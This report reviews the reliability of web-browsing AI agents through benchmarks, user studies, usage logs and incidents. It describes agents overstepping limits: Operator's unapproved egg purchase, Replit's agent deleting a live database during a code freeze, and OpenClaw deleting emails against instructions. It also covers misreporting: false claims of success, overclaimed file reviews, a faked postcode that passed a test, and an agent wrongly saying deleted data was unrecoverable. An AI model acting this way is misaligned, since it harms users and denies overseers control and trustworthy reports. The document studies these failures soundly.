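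Each task's rubric has 6.1 requirements on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models in the original tests, met an average of 68.9% of the requirements per task but all of them in only 44.5% of tasks.

The agent met 68.9% of the requirements overall, but its successes and failures clustered, so a user would not typically get about two-thirds of the work done. It fully completed 44.5% of tasks and met an average of only 44% of the requirements in the rest. If it had a 68.9% chance of meeting each requirement independently, it would meet all six in only about 11% of tasks.

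The value of an incomplete result depends on whether its parts are useful separately. Someone who gets the recipe and the video but no answer about the pot has still saved some time. A traveller who gets transport to 30 cities but no matching games has little use for the plan, and may have to redo the parts that looked finished.

Opus met every requirement in 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. Some of the drop comes from the limit of 100 steps, which it reached in 39% of all tasks. It completed many more tasks with 200 steps, but 100 steps already took about half an hour. In 6 of the 12 runs where Opus met no requirements, it kept researching and never produced the document the user asked for. GPT-5.4 more often made a good plan and then stopped after a few steps or none.

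The choice of tasks matters as well. An earlier draft of *Odysseys* had only 120 tasks, and Opus 4.6 completed 53% of them.

Newer results are higher. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports that the developers' own model completed 66.3% of tasks and met 80.4% of requirements. In the tasks it failed to complete, it met 42% of the requirements, about the same share as Opus. Changing the harness can help as much as changing the model. Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 write programs to control the browser, which raised its score from 33.5% to 60.1%.

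In October, *CUAWright* (2026) reported 77.5% for GPT-5.4 with a similar harness. However, it gives the same average number of steps, 76.1, as Lu and colleagues. Both scores may therefore describe the same runs, and 77.5% is perhaps the average share of requirements met. If so, the best published result for complete tasks is still 66.3%.

### Rubrics or a single verdict

*Odysseys* compared the verdicts of two automatic judges with those of people who checked 120 of Opus's runs against the rubrics. One judge checked each requirement separately, and the other used the Online-Mind2Web method, which gives a single verdict on the whole run.

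| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement beyond chance (κ) | Share of successful runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, all requirements met | 92.6% | 0.85 | 97.0% |
| Single verdict | 75.2% | 0.51 | 69.6% |

To check one requirement, the judge might only have to find evidence that, for example, a pot is available in light green. To give a single verdict on the whole run, it has to work out all the requirements itself, find evidence for each among dozens of screenshots, and combine its findings. It can fail a successful run by overlooking one screenshot, which probably explains why it missed almost a third of the successful runs.

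The comparison favours the rubrics because the people answered the same questions as the rubric judge. If a rubric leaves out something that matters to the user, the people and the judge will both miss it and still agree. The comparison also covered only one model.

Single verdicts seem to have narrowed the gap between strong and weak models. Opus scored 37.0% with single verdicts and 44.5% with rubrics, while the small model Qwen-3.5-9B scored 18.0% with single verdicts and 13.5% with rubrics. A company that relied on single verdicts might underestimate how much it would gain from the stronger model.

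### When the website causes the failure

Tests on live websites can quickly go out of date. The UI-Venus-2 evaluation left out about 48 WebVoyager tasks that were no longer possible and updated the dates in about 50 others. Such changes keep the test usable, but two WebVoyager scores may then be based on different tasks.

Many developers also remove tasks on sites that block them. Pham-Dinh and colleagues dropped 20 Online-Mind2Web tasks because nine sites blocked their network, which raised the score of one of their agents only from 25.7% to 26.1%. On WebVoyager, however, removing 107 blocked, impossible or outdated tasks raised the same agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. They report both figures and warn against comparing their results on the reduced sets with results on the full sets.

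Testing itself can make blocking worse. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw more checks for automated visitors as they sent more requests from one address, so they waited two minutes between tasks on the same site. A person who uses an agent once a day from home would probably meet fewer checks. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among the things that improved Browser Use's agent, so its 97% score may partly measure how well the company avoids detection. A customer using the same model in another browser would not get that benefit.

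Excluding blocked sites is reasonable when comparing models, but an agent that can't make a booking because the site blocks it has still failed its user. In ClawBench, a person completed every task in the same test browser, typically in four and a half minutes, so most of the sites that blocked agents were open to people.

Location can distort successes as well as failures. One ClawBench task was to get car insurance quotes from a US website, but the invented user lived in Toronto. The site rejected the Canadian postcode, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York and passed, even though a real driver in Toronto could not have used the quotes.

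### Whether long and state-changing tasks are still harder

Better models have narrowed the gap in completion rates between short (easy) and long (hard) tasks, but have not closed it. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and 32.4% of the hard ones, according to Steel.dev. For GPT-5.4, Lu and colleagues report 96.2% and 76.6%. The difference fell from 58 points to about 20, but GPT-5.4 still failed hard tasks six times as often as easy ones. The comparison is imperfect because people graded the older agent and WebJudge graded the newer one.

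The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are longer still, and most take people more than an hour. Claude Opus 5, a more recent model, leads a table for the benchmark with 77.7% of the partial credit, but it completed only 44.3% of the tasks. The tasks run on self-hosted websites and desktop software, so blocking by outside sites cannot explain the failures.

The newest scores for live sites come from a vendor, Browser Use. Its *Best model for browser agents*, dated October 29, 2026, covers 180 long tasks and ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first with 81.3 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra has 77.9. These scores are averages from weighted rubrics, so they do not measure how many tasks a model completed. In June, Browser Use reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed 80 out of 100 tasks on an older test that gave credit only for fully completed tasks.

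Recent evidence on state-changing tasks is scarcer. In late July 2026, Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% was still the best ClawBench score that Steel.dev listed, and no score for the leading models of autumn 2026 seems to be public. Those models would probably do better, since training or a different harness could reduce early exits like GPT-5.4's and unfinished forms like Sonnet's. But even with the full instructions, GPT-6 Astra completed only 58% of the action tasks in PersonaCUABench, which ran on replicas, so real websites could not block it. State-changing tasks also involve more logins, payments and identity checks than looking something up. An agent cannot finish the Lyon booking alone, for example, if the hotel site sends a code to the traveller's phone.

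## Studies of real users and records of use

In the tests on live websites, researchers knew what the agent should do and wrote it into the request. A real user, such as a traveller, has to work out alone what the agent should do, put it into words, and then judge whether the agent did it.

### Imagining what an agent can do

In 1988 Donald Norman described two difficulties that people have with technology, from door handles to computers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users face a gulf of execution when they cannot work out how to do what they want, and a gulf of evaluation when they cannot interpret the result. A traveller faces the first when they cannot find a hotel site's filter for free cancellation, and the second when they press "Book" and cannot tell whether the booking went through.

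Users of a web agent don't have to find the right button, but an empty text box doesn't show them what the agent can do or how much detail to give it. Subramonyam and colleagues call the resulting distance between what users intend and what they type the "gulf of envisioning". *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) divides it into a capability gap (not knowing what the system can do), an instruction gap (not knowing how to say what one needs) and an intentionality gap (not knowing what to expect or how to judge it). A traveller booking a room, for example, may not know whether the agent can look up a friend in the address book, whether to mention the number of nights, or how to check the finished booking. These categories help sort users' difficulties but do not show how common each one is.

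*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that non-experts write prompts without a systematic method and struggle to form a stable idea of how a language model works. Its title alludes to a study of this problem, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023). Shome, Krishnan and Das argue that the same weakness matters more with agents, because a poor prompt to a chatbot may require only one more message, while a poor prompt to an agent can start a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user realises that anything is wrong.

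### Beginners with Operator and Manus

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people in the United States use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most participants often used chatbots, but all were new to agents. Each had two 20-minute sessions and thought aloud while working. The possible tasks were to plan a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, to make slides for a ten-minute talk, and to decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and feasible, and participants generally managed them.

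Many participants did not know how much detail to give. They hesitated to send a prompt in case it set off a lot of unnecessary work, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Some tried to put everything into a perfect first message. Others typed only the first step and felt trapped when the agent treated it as the whole task. Splitting a request had helped the phone agents tested by Guo and colleagues, but in those tests a researcher or a scheduler kept track of the remaining steps. A beginner who sends one step at a time gets no such help unless the agent detects that more steps will follow.

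Participants had other preferences that they never told the agent. One complained that it had not asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two, or look out on the pool or the plaza. Many wanted to choose their own flights, because they weighed air miles, stops and departure times together in a way they found hard to put into words. Another participant said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Participants did not always need to give details, however. One expected to have to supply material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself.

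Participants also had trouble following what the agents were doing. Some wanted regular updates and others only the final result, but both groups found the logs hard to read, because important steps looked the same as routine ones. When Operator needed the user to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to "Take Over". Some participants thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and one said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

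Of the 31 participants, 14 met at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, so many participants did not realise that it had failed and instead blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves. This gulf of evaluation limits how far a company can rely on users to catch mistakes.

Correcting an agent was hard even for participants who saw what was wrong. Participants asked for a pause or stop button. Manus accepts new messages while it works, but some people feared that sending one would make it lose its progress. Several preferred to start again rather than ask for a change. One had asked the agent to remove a block of text from a slide, and the change seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides.

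Despite all this, participants liked the agents. They filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score is an average over only 9 to 13 people, so the ranking of the two agents is uncertain, especially for the $2,000 task. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may have raised the scores, since participants were charitable even when a task failed. People who don't notice a failure probably also give higher ratings than those who do, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking what the agent did.

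The study covers people's first hour with two products from 2025, one of which OpenAI has withdrawn. Users get better with practice, and showing them a plan in advance, as Google's auto browse does, may prevent some of the misunderstandings. But the participants were relatively young and used to generative AI, so other people might have more difficulty. Because nobody did the same tasks by hand for comparison, the study cannot show whether the agents saved time.

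### What 248 people wrote about their own browsing

*Odysseys* collected descriptions of web tasks from a larger group, 248 people in the United States and Britain, though they were not using an agent. Participants received a program that read their Chrome history and divided it into separate "journeys". For each journey, they described the task in the words they would use to prompt an AI tool.

A language model compared the labels given to 2,380 journeys with the pages that each person had visited, and judged 71.8% of the labels inaccurate. Some described several unrelated goals or were too vague to check. Others described what the person wanted rather than what the pages contained, such as "find a good laptop" for a visit to a single product page.

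"Find a good laptop" fails as a test task because a grader cannot verify it against one product page, but a real user might well type it, and an agent should be able to handle it, perhaps after asking about the budget. The 71.8% therefore does not measure how badly people write requests. The final selection of 696 journeys, 29.2% of the total, does not show how many people expressed themselves clearly either, because the researchers also removed tasks that were infeasible or required a login, and they could keep a journey by replacing its label with a better one.

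The remaining journeys were mostly short visits to a single site. To get longer tasks, the researchers had GPT-5.4 combine related journeys into 90 tasks and expand single journeys into another 80. For example, a price check at one New York bagel shop could become a comparison of several shops. The researchers wrote 30 more tasks themselves. The model also rewrote the requests to name specific websites and include details such as postcodes, price ranges and which tabs to leave open.

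Even the shortest of the resulting instructions has 76 words, compared with 29 in the Lyon request. Odysseys therefore starts from what people really looked up but largely replaces the wording they would have used. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can carry out a long, clear instruction, because everyone can agree on whether it succeeded, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle what the same person would have typed. Completion fell by 36% when the simulated users of PersonaCUABench reworded such tasks. No comparable figure exists for the 248 real people, because the researchers did not give those people's original labels to an agent.

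A better test might begin with the short label and let the person who wrote it answer the agent's questions. This would be slow and expensive, and the scores would be harder to compare because two people who wrote the same label could want different laptops.

### What people delegate

In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) used Perplexity's records to study what people ask a web agent to do when no researcher sets the task. The records cover the company's browser, Comet, from its launch on July 9 to October 22, 2025. Yang and colleagues counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. An automatic classifier sorted all such requests from 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent.

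Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. These were the ten most common tasks:

| Task | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% |
| Summarise or analyse research | 6.7% |
| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.6% |
| Search for products | 6.4% |
| Search for research | 6.0% |
| Summarise product information | 5.2% |
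| Manage account settings | 4.3% |
| Summarise course materials | 3.7% |
| Navigate courses | 3.3% |
| Search social media | 3.3% |

None of the ten tasks is a purchase or a booking, although editing a document or changing a setting does alter something. People may have preferred to pay for things themselves, or they may buy things less often than they look at them. The classifier's choice of task matched the label for 81% of a reference set of 1,000 requests, so small differences between the shares mean little.

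*Odysseys* leaves out tasks that need a login, so it misses much of what Comet's users asked for. In the records, Google's document sites, email services and LinkedIn together account for about a third of Comet requests, and people normally have to sign in to use them.

But the Comet records contain little about combined tasks. The agent of that period worked in a single web environment, so it was poorly suited to a request like the Lyon one, which requires moving between a rail site, a hotel site and an email account. Yang and colleagues also excluded the rare requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or another application. They warn that users may have divided larger jobs themselves and given the agent only some parts.

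A later study of Perplexity's more autonomous product, Computer, suggests that people ask more of a more capable agent. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Computer and to Perplexity's ordinary search. Computer worked unaided for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. Users more often gave Computer several interdependent tasks in a single request, and their follow-up messages were more often about checking and extending the result.

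If that pattern holds for web agents, the composition gap will matter more as products improve, because users will stop dividing tasks into smaller ones themselves. Their effort will also shift from giving instructions to checking results, which was a weak point for the beginners who used Operator. Dissatisfaction per request was 55% lower with Computer than with search, which is encouraging. But people choose which product to use, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each one and for what, and users who overlook an error have no reason to be dissatisfied.

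### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how people supervise an agent. The figures come mainly from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt Claude during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops.

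People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

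The explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And the users who reach 750 sessions are those who did not give up earlier, so some of the apparent change with experience could be a difference between people who stay and people who leave.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%), but rarely to change the requirements (5%). Claude stopped by itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), collect test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) or get approval (11%).

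Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These counts show that people who direct agents for a living also leave gaps in their requests and often fill them only after work has begun. The counts do not measure whether Claude asked the right questions.

It is doubtful that this applies well to travel bookings. A programmer can test the agent's code before anyone uses it and can usually undo a change. A traveller sees the consequences of a booking only after the agent has made it, so letting the agent proceed and stepping in later is riskier. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, software accounted for almost half, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. The irreversible share could be much higher for a web agent that shops and books.

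People also gain experience with agents much faster in programming. A later Anthropic study reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who gives a web agent one request a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions. Most people who book travel through an agent may therefore remain closer to the beginners than to the experts, which is a good reason to design the approval steps for beginners.

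### Unreliability as a worry

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, conducted by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people from 159 countries who took part. Their most frequent concern was unreliability (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Unreliability includes false statements, invented references, and checking that takes so long it cancels out the benefit.

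Participants could raise several concerns and named 2.3 on average, so unreliability was not necessarily the main worry of those who mentioned it. In a separate analysis of participants' experiences, some 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and about four-fifths of them had seen this happen themselves. Only 22% said that AI helps them decide. Still, 81% of participants said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it, so evidently many people keep using AI without fully trusting it.

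The interviews were about AI in general, and most of the problems behind the 26.7% were probably wrong answers rather than wrong actions. Anthropic notes that the participants were active users who had already found Claude valuable. People who had left because of its errors were less likely to take part, so the survey may understate how many have found AI unreliable. But every interview included a direct question about how AI could develop in ways contrary to the participant's values, which may have raised the figure.

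### Failures that leave the records

All the usage records come from early users. In the Comet study, people who had access before the general release were a third of users but made two-thirds of the requests to the agent. The average user who got access on the first day made nine times as many requests as the average user who got access on October 2. Much of this gap exists because the first group had access for 105 days and the last group for 20. If everyone had started using the agent as soon as they got access, the first group would have made less than twice as many requests per day as the last. The users also came largely from digital and office-based work, with 28% in digital technology.

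AI companies' own staff are even less typical users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) compares individual customers of OpenAI's Codex, a coding and work agent, with organisations and with OpenAI's employees. The employees have no usage limits and share their knowledge of the system, and the study treats their use as a possible indication of future use. Individual customers use Codex in more varied ways and have often not made it part of their regular work. Someone using an agent to plan a trip to Lyon probably has more in common with these customers than with OpenAI's staff.

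Existing research also concentrates on platforms based in the United States, with little evidence from Chinese or other services (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026).

A more serious problem is that people stop delegating tasks that go wrong. In an invented example, 100 people ask an agent to book a hotel every month and another 100 ask it to edit a document. The agent succeeds at 60% of the bookings and 95% of the edits, and anyone who sees a failure never asks for that kind of task again. By the third month, only 36 people still ask for bookings, while 90 ask for edits. The agent's overall success rate has risen from 77.5% to 85%, although it has not improved at either task. Bookings have fallen from half of all requests to 29%, which could be mistaken for a lack of interest in them.

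Disappointment with the agent may have changed what people asked Comet to do. Over the period of the study, the share of requests about travel and media fell while productivity, learning and careers gained, and travel was the topic that users were least likely to stay with from one request to the next. But the season could also explain the shift, because the study ran from summer into autumn, when fewer people plan holidays and university courses begin. Perplexity had also opened Comet to students worldwide in September. Users may have moved on from travel simply because people book it only occasionally. Yang and colleagues left the agent's common failures for later research. To separate the effect of disappointment from that of the season, Perplexity would have to report how often each kind of request failed and whether the people who made it tried again.

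## Incidents and false reports of success

Usage records show what people ask a web agent to do, but reveal little about what happens to them when it fails. Reports of individual incidents fill part of that gap, and so do tests that compare an agent's report with an independent record of its actions. For the person who delegated the task, the damage depends on what the agent changed and on what it said afterwards. The Lyon request could fail in at least four ways:

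| What the agent does | What the traveller believes | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no refundable room under 150 euros, stops and says so | The truth | A few minutes' search by hand |
| Books a room but never emails Ana, and does not mention it | Everything is done | Ana doesn't know where to go |
| Pays for a non-refundable room on the wrong night | Depends on the report | The price of a second room |
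| Reports a booking although the payment failed | There is a room | No bed at twenty past midnight |

The open failure does the least harm because the traveller learns of it while there is still time to act. How the others rank depends on the trip, since a missing email could be trivial or leave Ana waiting at the wrong station. They can also occur together, for example if the agent books the wrong night and then reports that it booked the right one.

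### Eggs that nobody ordered

Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's Operator for a week in 2025. In an account that the NZ Herald republished, he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He signed in to his grocery delivery services so that it could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his card's app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and delivery, a tip and other fees raised the total to $31.43.

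Operator went beyond the limit implied by "find". It also skipped the confirmation that OpenAI had designed it to request before any purchase. The company acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask, which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. The task may have made this error more likely. Shops often show their full delivery fees only at checkout, so an agent comparing total prices has to come within one click of ordering.

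Operator then reported the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thinks the checkout page probably hid some of the fees. In another test, Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked the page and saw that the plan was actually $13 cheaper than that. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the correct figure and added that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Fowler caught the $13 error only because the price was implausible, and he might well have accepted a wrong price of $50.

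### Instructions to wait

The second well-known case of 2025 involved Replit's programming agent, which builds software from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin was using it to make an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, he had told the agent to change nothing (a "code freeze") and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

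The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may just have generated a plausible answer. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but that explanation is generated text and not a log of what caused the deletion.

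Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the development database from the live one. This would have protected Lemkin's data whether or not the agent followed his instructions. Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's report.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. The agent worked in her email account rather than in a browser. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It had followed her rules for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails when she connected it to her main inbox. Her attempts to stop it remotely failed, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

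According to Dataconomy, the size of the new inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's constraint. This could happen if the harness shortens a record that has grown too long for the model and drops the user's original instruction. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since they could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. The small inbox that Yue had used successfully for weeks may never have triggered the process that removed her constraint, in which case it could not have revealed the problem.

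In all three cases, the agent kept working but stopped following a restriction. Lemkin and Yue had stated theirs explicitly, so more precise wording would probably not have helped. Agents in the AM-BENCH experiments broke every rule that the request left out, but these incidents show that agents can also break rules the user has stated.

### What a few cases can establish

A single case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Fowler's agent bought eggs without asking, which shows that an agent designed to ask before buying will not always do so. A detailed account can also show how a failure unfolds, including which instruction the agent failed to follow and how the user found out.

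Such accounts cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. Reporters also choose cases that make good stories, and Fortune (2026) covered Yue's case partly because she works in AI safety. An agent that forgets one item of a grocery order is unlikely to make the news, and a user who never notices the omission cannot report it. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent dramatic actions relative to unnoticed omissions.

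Repeated coverage can make one event look like several. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* is another record of Fowler's purchase. The reports about OpenClaw are all based on Yue's own posts, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary of the case.

Estimating an error rate requires choosing the tasks in advance and counting every result. Keegan (2025), in *OpenAI's “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer*, reports that in testing before its release, Operator made a consequential mistake, such as emailing the wrong person or getting a medication reminder wrong, 13% of the time. That figure applies only to one product and one set of test tasks.

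### Comparing the report with the record

A false report of success is an agent's statement that a task is done when the record shows that it is not. To measure how often this happens, a tester must record the agent's statement separately from the result. On WebPageBench, Emelyanov and colleagues compare the rate at which agents signal completion with the rate at which the imitation sites' event logs show success. They call the difference the completion-verification gap. It reached 41 points for GPT-5.6-luna in OpenManus, but its size and direction depended on the harness.

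The gap is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The published rates make it possible to count each kind of error over the 152 tasks:

| Model and harness | Signalled as finished | Actually completed | Gap | False reports of success | Completed without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenManus | 152 | 90 | +41 points | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, OpenHands | 97 | 95 | +1 point | 5 | 3 |
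| Gemini-3.8-flash, OpenHands | 70 | 87 | −11 points | 1 | 18 |
| Fara-1.5-27B, screenshots only | 95 | 95 | 0 points | 11 | 11 |

Eleven of Fara's 95 finish signals were false, even though its gap was zero. In OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna signalled success on every task, so a user could not tell from the signal which tasks it had completed. It completed almost the same number of tasks in OpenHands, but 92 of its 97 signals there were correct, so a user could rely on its reports.

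These counts have limits. A run that ends in a software error counts as unfinished, even if the agent had done the work. A finish signal is also less informative than a written report, since an agent might signal that it has finished but mention a problem in its message to the user.

### False success in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined what agents wrote to customers in 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench. In this successor to τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In a typical false success, the agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database contains no refund.

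Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the final message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as honest reports of failure. People checked 200 of the runs and agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of them. Of all the failed runs, 36% falsely claimed success, 44% honestly reported failure and the rest were unclear.

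| Customer service for | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | about 10% |
| Shop | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecoms company | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether the problem has gone away, which may explain the low rate. But this is only one set of tasks, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

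The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but it tended to infer that an action must have worked without checking. Differences between models may partly reflect their harnesses. On WebPageBench, the share for GPT-5.6-luna was 9% in the OpenHands harness (5 of 57 failures) and 100% in OpenManus.

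Advani found an even higher share, 75.8%, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. But the models tested were much older, and the figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent reported nothing. Neither benchmark involves operating a browser, and Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web navigation.

### Reports that leave out unfinished work

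An agent's report can also mislead by omission. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and state what their review had covered. The tasks included auditing a billing service for security problems and turning a backlog of work into a plan. The files fitted into each model's memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

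Even by this lenient standard, agents failed to read every file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- In 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 27.5%, it did not mention that the review was incomplete.
- In 19.6%, it disclosed the gap.

About 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and it was not reliably lower for more capable models within a family. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring an agent to delegate to helper agents increased the number of files read. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

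A language model classified the reports, but the researchers gave it the list of unread files, so it only had to compare each report with known facts. The high rates partly reflect the researchers' choice of tasks. They made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five scenarios. The agents also read files rather than websites, but a web agent faces a similar task when a traveller asks it to compare the cancellation terms of 20 hotels. It could open six of the pages and present the result as a comparison of all 20.

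None of this requires an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of finished work, because the person or program grading a run may be unable to tell a complete job from a convincing summary. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came after that change, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The study did not test whether training caused the misleading reports.

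### The cost of checking

If an agent sometimes reports success wrongly or skips part of a task without saying so, the user has reason to doubt every result, including the correct ones. The user would have to deal only with the failures if the agent always reported them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Lyon booking takes 20 minutes by hand. Typing the request takes 2 minutes, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Checking the booking, the card payment and the email to Ana takes 6 minutes. If the traveller learns of a failure in time, redoing the task takes 20 minutes. An error the traveller discovers only on arrival causes as much trouble as 100 minutes of work.

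| How the traveller books | Average cost per booking |
|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes |
| With an agent that reports every failure, checking nothing | 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 minutes |
| With an agent that always reports success, checking everything | 2 + 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 minutes |
| With an agent that always reports success, checking nothing | 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 minutes |

Both agents complete the same 80% of bookings. Unreliable reports alone double the cost from 6 to 12 minutes, and a traveller who trusts them would do better without the agent. With a check of every result, the time saved is

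pT − w − k

where p is the success rate, T the time by hand, w the time to write the request and k the time to check. Here that is 16 − 2 − 6 = 8 minutes. If checking took 14 minutes, the agent would save no time at all.

Checking is worthwhile only if false reports of success are common enough. When a report is false, a 6-minute check cuts the loss from 100 minutes to 20, saving 80. Checking every report therefore saves time on average if more than 6/80, or 7.5%, of the agent's reports of success are false. At the rates from WebPageBench, the traveller could trust GPT-5.6-luna in OpenHands, where 5.2% of its finish signals were false, but would have to check everything it did in OpenManus, where 40.8% were. Users of commercial products rarely know how often an agent's reports of success are false. Google tells users of auto browse that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to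 protect themselves, and that its safeguards are no substitute.

An omission is also harder to spot than a mistake. The traveller can see a wrong date in the confirmation, but has to check the report against each part of the original request to notice that it never mentions Ana. In the file reviews, agents that disclosed a gap missed 77% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. The reviews with disclosed gaps were still less likely to mislead, because the reader knew that more work remained.

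Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* describes how checking an agent's work can use up the time it saves. The reporter, Nicholas De Leon, asked three AI browsers to book a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson. Perplexity's Comet lost the location and searched in the Caribbean before correcting itself. It took almost three minutes. Atlas took about 90 seconds, but De Leon found it just as easy to use a restaurant app on his phone.

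De Leon also asked for a table comparing two laptops, with the product pages open in tabs. Comet said that it could not reach the manufacturers' pages and had used other sources, so he no longer trusted the table and had to verify it himself. A warning like this saves the user the most time when it says exactly which part to check. All three browsers summarised his last five emails accurately, taking between 40 seconds and two and a half minutes. This was one person's trial with one or two attempts per task, so it illustrates the burden of checking an agent's work but does not measure it.

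Software could do some of this work, but a second language model may be a poor choice. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents on τ²-bench had succeeded. The best of them rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program that learned which words accompany false successes scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen, but only 67% to 70% when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse.

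Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs for human review, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with 7% in the program's test. A perfect judge that flagged only 10% of runs would therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes.

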